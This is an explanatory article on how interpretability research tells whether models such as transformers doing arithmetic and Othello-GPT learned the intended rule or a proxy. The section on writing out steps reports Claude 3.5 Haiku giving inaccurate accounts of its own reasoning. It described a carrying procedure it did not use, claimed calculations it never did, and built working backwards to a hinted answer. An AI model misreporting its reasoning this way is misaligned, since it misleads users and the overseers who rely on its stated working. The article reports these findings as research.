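# Models that learn an accurate proxy instead of the intended rule, and how to tell from the inside

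## What does it mean for a model to learn a proxy for the intended rule?

Designers train a machine-learning model by collecting inputs with the right answers and running an optimisation procedure that adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until its outputs match those answers. The designers have a rule in mind, such as "add these two numbers" or "accept this file if it is well formed", but they don't write it into the model. They usually count training as a success when the model scores well on examples they held back from training. But a model can score well using a different rule if that rule gives the same answers on nearly all of those examples.

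Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside a neural network to look for evidence that scores cannot provide. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run radically different computations, with one relying on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts.

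### The disagreement set

The intended rule f, also called the ground truth, is the function that gives each input the answer the designers want. The model computes a function g. If g agrees with f on nearly all training inputs but not on all inputs, g is a proxy heuristic, or proxy. The inputs on which they differ form the disagreement set, D = {x : f(x) ≠ g(x)}.

Let P be the training distribution, which gives the probability of each input in training, and let Q be another distribution, such as that of the inputs users send a year later. Inputs drawn from P are called in-distribution, and those drawn from Q out-of-distribution. A model that computes g errs exactly on D, so its error rate is P(f ≠ g) in training and Q(f ≠ g) after the shift. The model stays the same, and only the probability of D changes. A small P(f ≠ g) limits Q(f ≠ g) only when Q resembles P. If no input is more than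 k times as likely under Q as under P, the error rate can grow at most k-fold, but no such k exists if Q contains inputs that P never produces.

Testing on more data from P may not reveal the proxy. Suppose the disagreement set has probability ε under P. Then N independent test items all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.0001 and N = 1,000, this is about 90%, so the model would get a perfect score on about nine in ten such test sets. A 95% chance of including at least one disagreement requires about 3/ε items, here 30,000, and a single wrong answer among 30,000 is easy to mistake for a labelling error. If ε is zero, no number of test items from P is enough.

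When f and g score alike on P, something other than the score determines which one training produces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. They studied production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying choices that don't affect this performance, such as the random seed. The resulting models gave different results on stress tests, which are inputs built to probe one particular behaviour. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes a measure of underspecification based on the number of ways to fit the same data that lead to different out-of-distribution predictions.

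The problem is worse when using the proxy improves accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Because the ink carried some of the doctors' judgement, a classifier that ignored it would have been less accurate on P.

### Brackets, judged by nesting or by counting

A string of round brackets is nested when every closing bracket pairs with an earlier opening one and no bracket is left unpaired. One way to check this is to read the string from left to right and track the depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Rule f accepts a string as nested if the depth never drops below zero and ends at zero. A simpler rule, g, requires only that the depth end at zero, so it accepts any string with as many opening brackets as closing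 ones.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) state both rules formally in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of openers and closers among the first j symbols of a string of length n, counting requires o(n) = c(n), while nesting requires both this and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j. The rules therefore disagree only on strings that counting accepts and nesting rejects, the shortest of which is `)(`.

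Of the 184,756 strings of length 20 with ten opening and ten closing brackets, 167,960 are not nested, and these make up the disagreement set. They can be counted by flipping every bracket after the first place where the depth reaches −1, which always gives a string with nine openers and eleven closers. Each of the 167,960 strings with nine openers and eleven closers arises this way exactly once, because its depth must also reach −1 and flipping again restores the original. The remaining 16,796 strings are nested, which is exactly 1 in 11 (for length 2m the share is 1 in m + 1).

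What this does to the accuracy of g depends entirely on where the strings come from:

| Strings drawn evenly from | Error of the counting rule |
| --- | --- |
| nested strings and strings with unequal counts | 0% |
| all strings of length 20 | 16% |
| equal-count strings of length 20 | 91% |
| equal-count strings that are not nested | 100% |

Li and colleagues trained 270 models on a million strings of the kind in the top row, half satisfying both rules and half satisfying neither. Every equal-count string in that set is also nested, so counting alone classifies the whole set correctly. The models did not all follow the same rule.

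In the bracket example, anyone who suspects that the model is counting can test it on `)(`. They don't need to know anything about its internals, because the intended rule f is easy to compute and the proxy g is easy to guess. Testing is harder when nobody has guessed g, when f and g disagree too rarely for anyone to find a case by luck, or when people cannot work out f for the inputs that matter.

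### Memorisation, and algorithms nobody expected

A model could also get every training string right by storing it with its label. The formal definition of memorisation in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (2024) requires only that the network's output match the label for every training pair, so a network that computes f also qualifies. We use a narrower sense here, in which a memorising model answers from stored examples and has no basis for answering on a new string. Held-out test items from P detect such a model, which is much of the reason for using them. They don't detect counting, because it gives an answer for every string and that answer is correct on P.

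A strange-looking computation isn't necessarily a proxy either. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which is clock arithmetic, with 59 numbers instead of 12. Some networks placed each number at an angle on a circle and added the angles, as one would expect. Others averaged the two numbers' points on the circle, a procedure that no one had described before and that Zhong and colleagues named Pizza. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can determine the sum from the line the midpoint falls on.

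The Pizza method works poorly when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines cross. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs give a weak signal. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

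If the circles together give the right remainder for every pair, the disagreement set is empty and the network computes f in an unusual way. A single circle would be a poor proxy. The two kinds of network may not even use different algorithms, because whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on how abstractly one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined both kinds and found in each an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for recovering a number from its remainders under several divisors.

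### When narrow rules cover every case

These definitions run into difficulty when the set of possible inputs is finite, because for any fixed maximum length, some finite list of narrow rules equals f. For example, a rule for brackets might accept a string if the counts are equal, the first symbol is an opener and the last is a closer. This rule doesn't depend on nesting depth, but it agrees with correct nesting on every string up to length 4. At length 6 it makes exactly one mistake, `())(()`, which an extra clause would fix. It needs 6 such exceptions at length 8, 28 at length 10 and 31,824 at length 20.

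*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules, each right on some inputs, whose summed contributions produce the answer. One of these rules favours results between 150 and 180. The paper places this mechanism between memorisation and a robust algorithm. Llama3-8B, the main model studied, reads each whole number from 0 to 1,000 as a single unit, so there are only about a million pairs of such numbers to add. A large enough bag of heuristics could in principle add every pair correctly. The model would still be using heuristics, but it would not have learned a proxy on that domain, because "proxy" describes which function a model computes rather than how it computes it.

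How a model computes its answer depends partly on which variables it uses. The nesting rule uses the running depth, while the patched rule uses the two end symbols, the totals and a list of special strings. Two computations can give the same output for every input in a domain and still respond differently when someone changes an intermediate value.

Another part of the question is whether the model uses one procedure for all inputs. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) roughly estimates that a multiplication table for single digits takes about 700 bits, and a table for all numbers below 100 takes about 70,000. (The second figure is an underestimate, since it allows 7 bits per entry and the larger products need 14.) The small table plus about 100 bits of rules for carrying reproduces the large one, and also works for numbers of any length. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) includes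 the same property in its definition of an algorithm as a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that implement it.

Finding narrow rules in a network does not settle whether it learned the intended rule, because those rules may together implement a general algorithm. Hardware that adds two numbers in parallel, for example, consists of many small logical checks, and somebody inspecting them one by one would see only local rules. Complexity theorists handle this by asking whether a single finite program can generate the right circuit for every input size. Researchers studying a network similarly have to ask whether its rules follow a common pattern that a short description could generate, and failing to find such a description does not show that none exists.

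The practical consequences appear on inputs outside the domain. The depth procedure works unchanged at length 22, but the list of exceptions has no entry for inputs that long. This can be hard to test in a real network, because the network has a maximum input length or because larger inputs arrive in a different form. For example, Llama3-8B receives a number too large for its vocabulary as several tokens. A bag of heuristics does no harm if it equals f on every input the system will ever receive, but a high score on a sample from P does not establish that it does.

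### Looking inside a transformer

Most of the relevant evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, numbers or single brackets, and gives each position a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to it and leaves the rest in place, so the vector works as a running total. Researchers call it the residual stream. If h is the stream on entering a layer, the layer computes

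h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The attention part consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one to that position and the ones before it, and copies over their contents in those proportions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes one number, its activation, from the stream and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number back to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible answer.

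One layer is enough to count brackets. Suppose every `(` contributes +1 and every `)` contributes −1 along some direction. A head that attends evenly to the whole string then writes a multiple of o(n) − c(n), the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, to the final position, and the MLP checks whether it is zero. A second layer is enough to check nesting as well. The same first-layer head computes the sign of the depth at every position, neurons flag the positions where it is negative, and a head in the second layer collects the flags.

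A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some quantity off the activations. As Barez and colleagues stress, a successful probe shows that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. For example, the head in the counting network applies the same weights at every position, so it computes the sign of the depth at every position, even though the network uses the result only at the end of the string. A probe would find the sign at the earlier positions too, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network checks nesting.

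Probes have also had limited success on the general question. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) set up a competition in which entrants receive an olympiad mathematics problem, a model that solves it and a way of altering the problem, and must predict whether the model will still succeed after the alteration. In trials on one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe reached at most 58% (±7.5 points), compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier based on the model's internal confidence signals reached 69% (±10).

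Researchers have to intervene in a network to find out what it uses. One way is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and seeing how the network's answer changes. If the answer doesn't change, the network may not use the component, or another part of the network may have compensated for its loss.

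Activation patching is a more specific test. The researcher runs the network on one input, saves an activation, and inserts it at the same place during a run on another input. The researcher then measures how the output changes, for example in the logit of the correct answer. For instance, `(())` is correctly nested, while `())(` has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but closes one too many at the third symbol. Copying the first layer's output at that third position from the run on `())(` into the run on `(())` changes the two-layer nesting network's answer from yes to no, but has no effect in the counting network.

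A circuit is the subset of a network's components that carries out a particular task. To check a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, the share of the network's performance that remains. Nikankin and colleagues compute this as (C − E)/(M − E), where M is the score of the full model, C the score of the circuit alone and E the score with every component ablated. Faithfulness depends on the inputs used to measure it. If every equal-count string in the test set is also nested, a circuit can have a faithfulness of 1 whether it checks for nesting or only for equal counts.

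## Do language models add numbers or combine rules of thumb?

Developers train a language model to predict the next token of text, and it learns to complete "226 − 68 =" with 158 as a by-product, so researchers have to work out how it does this. Nikankin and colleagues, who introduced the "bag of heuristics" account, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. These models came out between 2021 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the findings, though well documented, are now historical.

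Two of the four models did poorly on the task. The table shows the share of problems each model got right when both numbers were between 0 and 300 and the answer fit in one token.

| Model | + | − | × | ÷ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Division here means whole-number division, so a model that always answered 0 would be right on about half of the problems. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the mechanism using only problems that the model had answered correctly, so their account describes how the models get answers right. They examined the errors separately.

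### Following 226 − 68 through Llama3-8B

The researchers began with activation patching, inserting into the run on "226 − 68 =" the activation of one attention head or MLP from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". Let r be the original answer, 158, and r′ the other problem's answer, 38. If P is the model's probability for an answer before the patch and P\* the probability after it, the effect of the patch is

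½ · [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ].

The first term grows when the patch makes 38 more likely, and the second grows when it makes 158 less likely. Averaging over many problems gives each component an importance score.

MLPs scored higher than attention heads, and the important components work in sequence. The first layer's MLP adds information about each number at that number's own position. One of its neurons activates for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads then copy information to the position of the equals sign, one each from the first number, the operator and the second number. From layer 16 onwards, the MLPs at that last position produce the answer. A probe could read the answer there from about the same layer, but not at the earlier positions.

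This circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations. Faithfulness is based on the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, so 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of problems right. If a wrong answer's logit is slightly higher than the correct one's, the circuit gets the problem wrong, but the ratio is still close to 1.

In each of the later MLPs, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and looked up which answers its output vector promotes. The rule that favours results between 150 and 180 comes from a neuron in layer 24, and it contributes to the answer 158 for 226 − 68. A neuron in layer 29 responds to differences divisible by 8, and one in layer 30 promotes 0 when the two numbers are equal, so neither of these rules applies to 226 − 68.

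A few rules of this kind can together give the answer, though no single one does. Of the 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If one neuron promotes numbers in that range, another promotes numbers ending in 8, and a third promotes numbers with that remainder, 158 gets all three contributions and every other number gets at most two. The model's actual rules are more numerous and less exact than these.

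Nikankin and colleagues sorted the rules into five types. Three describe one of the two numbers or the answer: it lies in some range, leaves a certain remainder when divided by some number, or matches a digit pattern such as "5 in the tens place". The fourth is that the two numbers are equal, and the fifth, for division, is that the answer is one of a small set. They counted a neuron as following a rule that applies to k problems if at least 60% of the k problems on which the neuron contributed most fitted the rule. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation (200 in each of 16 layers) matched at least one rule. This figure alone is weak evidence that the model works by these rules, because the list contained many ranges, remainders and patterns, and the researchers drew it up after looking at the neurons.

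### What happens when the rules are removed

Ablation gives stronger evidence. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues set all the matching neurons to zero and measured accuracy on 100 problems the rule applies to and 100 it doesn't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points on the relevant problems, from about 95%, and by less on the others. The model still solved most of the relevant problems, as one would expect if several rules support each answer. Some neurons also don't activate on all the problems their rule covers.

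The researchers then started from a single problem, listed the rules that apply to it, and ablated the neurons that best match those rules. This turned far more correct answers into wrong ones than ablating the same number of neurons that match irrelevant rules. They could therefore use the two numbers and the correct answer to identify the neurons the model depends on for a problem.

They were less successful at explaining why the model gets some problems wrong. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more applicable neurons on average, so a shortage of applicable rules doesn't seem to explain the errors. These neurons did add slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit when the model was wrong, but a small difference in averages over 100 problems isn't enough to list the disagreement set in advance.

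Pythia's developers published copies of the model saved during training, so Nikankin and colleagues could check whether a different mechanism had come first. They examined the final copy, from step 143,000, and earlier ones back to step 23,000, the first that could do arithmetic reasonably well. The final rule neurons appeared gradually. In the intermediate copies, the rule neurons that would last to the end accounted for 79% of what all the rule neurons contributed. Ablating 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every copy, so the model seems to have relied on these neurons from step 23,000 on. The comparison doesn't cover earlier training.

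### Numbers as waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) started from how models represent numbers and found more regularity. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, they further trained GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, on sums of two numbers up to 260. It answered 99.7% of held-out sums correctly. They then used Fourier analysis to split what each layer adds to the logits of the possible answers into waves that repeat at regular intervals along the number line. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and some waves with much longer periods were also strong.

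If the correct sum is s, a well-aligned wave with period T and strength A adds

A · cos(2π(n − s)/T)

to the logit of each candidate answer n. For 15 + 93 = 108, the wave with period 2 raises all even numbers, and the wave with period 10 raises 98, 108, 118 and so on. All four short waves peak together at every tenth number, so they determine the last digit but cannot separate 108 from 98. The long waves are highest somewhere near 108 and favour numbers in that neighbourhood. They don't need to peak at exactly 108, because the short waves do the fine work.

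Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering waves out of the attention and MLP outputs. With no filter, the model was right 99.7% of the time.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

So the MLPs mostly supply the approximate size of the answer, and attention supplies much of the last digit. The errors fit this too. Without the long waves in the MLPs, the model was often off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without the short waves in attention, it was off by less than 6.

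When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition alone, starting from random weights, it scored 94.4%. It had no strong short waves and was often off by one. Its method is a good example of a proxy, because it estimates the size of the sum, usually closely enough to get the right number. The short waves apparently come from pre-training on general text. A smaller model, GPT-2-small, reached only 54% when trained on addition from scratch, but 100% when the researchers gave it the pre-trained vectors for the number tokens and started the other weights at random.

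### Adding angles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed a complete procedure for how language models add. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They describe a model as representing a number a by nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like a hand on a dial with T marks. The circles and the linear term a together form a generalised helix.

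To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they replaced its internal vector for the first number with one from a fitted helix. The real vector raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21. The nine directions that capture most of the variation in the vectors raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what the model needs for addition.

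Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as in the Clock method that some small networks use for modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. The angles could be added with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y,

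where x = 2πa/T and y = 2πb/T. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this step in the network. They have good evidence for what goes into the middle layers and what comes out, and only a guess about the calculation in between.

They also suggest why a model would use circles instead of adding positions along a line. GPT-J's number vectors lie very close to a line (R² = 0.997), but when the researchers added numbers along it, they got fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J got over 80%. Small deviations from the line are enough to shift the result to a neighbouring number. A circle with period 10 tolerates more noise because it has only ten positions to tell apart.

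The wave structure also accounts for the kind of mistakes the model makes. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the final conversion into logits, where the strong period-10 wave also raises the logits of the numbers 10 above and 10 below the answer. Small models trained only to add can have trouble with carrying, and a missed carry would also give an answer that is 10 too low. But if missed carries were the cause, the last digits of the two numbers should add up to 10 or more especially often in those errors, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant sign of this.

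Zhou and colleagues found that errors by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were always multiples of 10. This fits the wave account but doesn't confirm it, because the researchers couldn't examine the models' internals.

### Two paths in Claude

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. The researchers trained a substitute network to reproduce the model's computations using features, units that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then traced how these features influence each other on a single input.

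For 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum and the other determines its last digit. On the first path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for a sum of about 92. On the second, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

The feature for 6 plus 9 works like a single entry in an addition table, but it applies quite generally, including in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal has published one volume a year since volume 1 in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

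Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked the same question about the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues had described. They gave three Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the same calculations as plain arithmetic expressions, Python code and word problems. Accuracy varied considerably with the form. On multiplication, Llama-3-8B scored 75% on plain expressions, 97% on code and 65% on word problems. Yet many of the most important neurons were the same across all three forms. Keeping only these shared neurons in the later MLPs preserved nearly all performance on addition and subtraction, and removing them reduced performance far more than removing random neurons.

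Naganna and colleagues also took problems that a model solved in one form and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that failures mostly come from different activations in a shared circuit. But in the successful run the later layers have already begun to produce the answer, so the patch may just copy the answer, and the original failure could lie earlier in the network. The shared neurons also don't always follow the same rules. On average, only 31% matched exactly the same set of rule types in all three forms, although the sets overlapped substantially.

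### Do these accounts conflict?

Nikankin and colleagues call the Fourier account a partial view of a more complex mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark present their procedure as a real algorithm. But the two accounts largely describe the same thing at different levels. A neuron that reads the period-5 circle and activates near one angle will look like a rule about remainders after division by 5, and one that reads the straight-line term or a long wave will look like a rule about ranges. The two paths in Claude correspond to the long and short waves.

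The rules even seem to require something like the circles. For a neuron to activate when a difference is between 150 and 180, some part of the network must have already subtracted the numbers, at least roughly. Labelling the neuron with a range doesn't explain that subtraction.

The two accounts disagree about whether the model first computes the sum and then produces the answer from it. In the Clock account, the middle layers build one representation of a + b that the later layers depend on. Nikankin and colleagues describe independent rules combined in no particular order. Their ablations don't distinguish between the two accounts, because neurons that use a shared sum would also match simple rules, and removing them would also hurt performance on the problems those rules cover.

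For GPT-J, the evidence favours a shared sum. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for a + b accounts for the state at the last position better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 also affect the answer mainly through later layers, as expected if their output is an intermediate result that those layers use. The helix fits Llama3.1-8B less well, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses modified or additional methods.

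Some rules don't fit the wave description well either. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron for differences divisible by 8, which isn't one of the helix's periods, and Claude has features for numbers that begin with particular digits. The helix also did worse than generic directions on three other tasks, including whole-number division by 5. The studies also cover different ranges, since Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and Nikankin and colleagues went up to 300. GPT-J's number vectors change abruptly at 100, so a procedure that holds for two-digit numbers may not extend to larger ones. As of April 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) described a unified explanation as an open problem.

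### Is a bag of heuristics all there is?

Some people go further and suggest that every neural network is a bag of heuristics. Under this hypothesis, each layer contains many simple functions learned from the training data, such as lookups and yes-or-no tests, and later layers use their outputs. Researchers have described a model trained on the board game Othello similarly.

One objection is that the hypothesis rules nothing out, because a large enough bag of simple functions can carry out any computation, including long multiplication and chess search. Its defenders reply that people should also be able to understand the pieces, a claim that could be shown to be false. But simple pieces don't guarantee an understandable whole, since a processor is hard to understand even though each of its billions of logic gates is easy to understand.

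The hypothesis would make testable predictions if it limited how heuristics combine. For example, it could require that each heuristic depend on fewer than five earlier ones, or be understandable without studying many others. Nikankin and colleagues' version is more specific because they name the heuristics and predict which problems the model will do worse on when a particular one is removed.

Another question is when combined heuristics deserve to be called an algorithm. Shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, provide a test. A model that relies on familiar cases should do best at a shift of 13, by far the most common in online text. A model that moves through the alphabet step by step, with some chance of error at each step, should do best at small shifts. GPT-4 showed both patterns when allowed to write out its reasoning. Its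 accuracy rose sharply at 13, but it was also better at small shifts than their rarity would suggest.

Some people take the second pattern as evidence of a general procedure. Others point out that a model could produce the same pattern by repeatedly applying small rules ("a becomes b", "b becomes c"). Both explanations can be true, because small rules can together implement a general algorithm. But if the model can only chain a few of them, it has a proxy that fails on longer shifts.

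### Writing out the steps

In all the experiments on sums, the model gives its answer in one step, as a single token. When a model writes out its working, each intermediate result becomes part of the input for the next step, so the heuristics only have to get one step right at a time. In column addition, each step combines two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. A bag of heuristics that is right on all 200 can add numbers of any length the model has room to write, provided the model also copies and lines up the digits correctly.

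Even if each step independently fails only one time in a thousand, about 5% of 50-digit sums will contain a mistake. But these are random slips in carrying out the right procedure, and checking the work can catch them, whereas a one-step proxy gives the same wrong answer to the same problem every time.

This only helps if the model uses the steps it writes. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got its answer to 36 + 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They found no such procedure in the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned how to explain arithmetic from text written by people, and separately learned how to do it.

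Written working that comes before the answer can also mislead. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led to the hinted value. Following the hint is a proxy, since it gives the correct answer whenever the hint is right. The disagreement set consists of the problems with wrong hints, and on the rest the working can look sound.

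## Has a model of a game or of planets learned the rules or local cues?

The rules of a board game depend on which pieces are on which squares, so researchers can look for the board position inside a model of the game, whereas a model that adds two numbers has few intermediate results to look for. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, along a row, column or diagonal, between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

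Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, in 2023. They trained it on lists of moves from games played with random legal moves. It learned to predict legal next moves without receiving the board or the rules, and its top prediction is illegal only about 0.01% of the time.

### A board inside the network

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the early evidence that the model keeps track of the board. Li's group trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Small neural networks had error rates as low as 1.7%, but a powerful probe may work out some of the board state itself. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent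 World Representation* reports that linear probes are more than 99% accurate from the end of layer 4 on if the labels are "mine", "yours" and empty, from the point of view of the player about to move.

Researchers then edited the activations until the probes decoded a different board, and the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board. So the model uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

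But a network can represent the board without computing it by a general procedure. It might work out which discs each move traps, or it might combine thousands of special cases. As long as the resulting board is right, the probes and the edits would give the same results either way.

### Neuron L1N421

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces part of this computation, starting early in one game, just after a player has taken A4, on the top edge. (Letters stand for rows here, so B4, C4 and D4 lie directly below.) After layer 0, a probe gives C4 about equal chances of belonging to either player. After layer 1, it correctly classifies C4 as "theirs", meaning it belongs to the player who has just moved.

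Neuron 421 in layer 1 (L1N421) makes the largest single contribution to this change. When active, it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" in the residual stream. It gets a strong positive input when A4 is the latest move, partly through a layer 0 neuron that detects that move. Using A4 as a cue is a reasonable rule of thumb, because a player who takes A4 has often trapped discs in the column below. But A4 can also trap discs only along the top row or a diagonal, which leaves the column unchanged. In 50 games, the neuron behaved as follows.

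| After a player takes A4 | Games | L1N421 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B4 and C4 are both "theirs" | 37 | active, correctly |
| B4 or C4 is empty | 6 | inactive |
| Both are occupied, but at least one is "mine" | 7 | active, wrongly |

Another neuron, L0N377, keeps L1N421 inactive when B4 is empty. When a player takes A4, L0N377 normally activates and sends L1N421 a negative input that outweighs the positive one. But if someone has already played B4, three attention heads in layer 0 pass a large negative signal to L0N377. This switches L0N377 off, so L1N421 can activate. A similar check presumably exists for C4, but the case study doesn't trace it.

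The resulting rule is that if a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 count as "theirs". This is a proxy for the real rule about trapped discs, and the seven games in the last row belong to its disagreement set. In those games the network took longer to identify the right owner, but did so by layer 4. L1N421's response to A4 explains only 20 to 25% of the original change at C4. The next two neurons, which also respond to A4 and affect discs in the same column, account for roughly another 30%. The rule doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

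### Neurons for legal moves

The case study was part of a 2024 project whose members concluded that Othello-GPT probably computes the board with many independent local rules. They couldn't rule out that it also has a single compact algorithm.

They found local rules in the next stage too, where the network turns the board into legal moves. A move is legal if at least one line from the empty square has the right pattern, such as one opposing disc followed by one of the player's own. Othello has 1,036 of these patterns, 15 to 18 for each square. The researchers treated each neuron as an on/off detector and measured how well it picked out positions containing any of a set of patterns, using the F1 score, which is 1 only if a detector has no misses and no false alarms. On 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Of these, the neurons in layers 4 to 6 that were specific to a single move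 covered 75.2% of all the patterns. Counting all neurons that scored above 0.9 raised the coverage to 90.6%.

The researchers found few of these neurons in layers 0 to 2. Ablating one in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and changed that of other moves by 0.03%. Ablating one in layer 7 raised the probability of its move by 15%, so the neurons there suppress legal moves. The researchers suggest that this evens out the probabilities, since random training games make every legal move equally likely.

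Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, predicting its activation from the board, the last move and the discs that had just changed colour. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When they replaced well-explained neurons with the trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but when they removed those neurons, accuracy dropped sharply.

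A finer test gave weaker results. For each square, Singh and colleagues ablated the neurons for one pattern that makes a move there legal. They then compared positions that contained this pattern with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. Outside the central 4×4 squares, the move lost more than 90% of its probability in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second. The neurons therefore affect the move's probability when the pattern their trees describe is present, but in most of those positions something else kept the probability from falling that far. Singh and colleagues conclude that there are other mechanisms they have not found.

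Maar (2025) found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board, which doesn't fit the local-rule description. This is mild evidence against the idea that rule neurons explain everything. It doesn't refute the rules that researchers have found, since both mechanisms could contribute to the model's representation of the same board.

### What eight layers allow

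Finding local rules would be stronger evidence of what training tends to produce if the network could have learned something more general. A person following a game updates the board after each move, which takes up to 60 steps in sequence. Othello-GPT has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. Each layer can use information from earlier moves, but only what the layers before it computed there. If the board after move 20 is ready at layer 5, layer 6 can use it when processing move 21, and layer 7, the last layer, can use that result for move 22.

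A component that works out which discs change colour would need the finished board from the previous move, so it would run into this limit. The network has to compute all the boards largely in parallel, using partly worked-out information about earlier moves. The best it can do may be to label a disc as probably the opponent's, which a later layer can correct.

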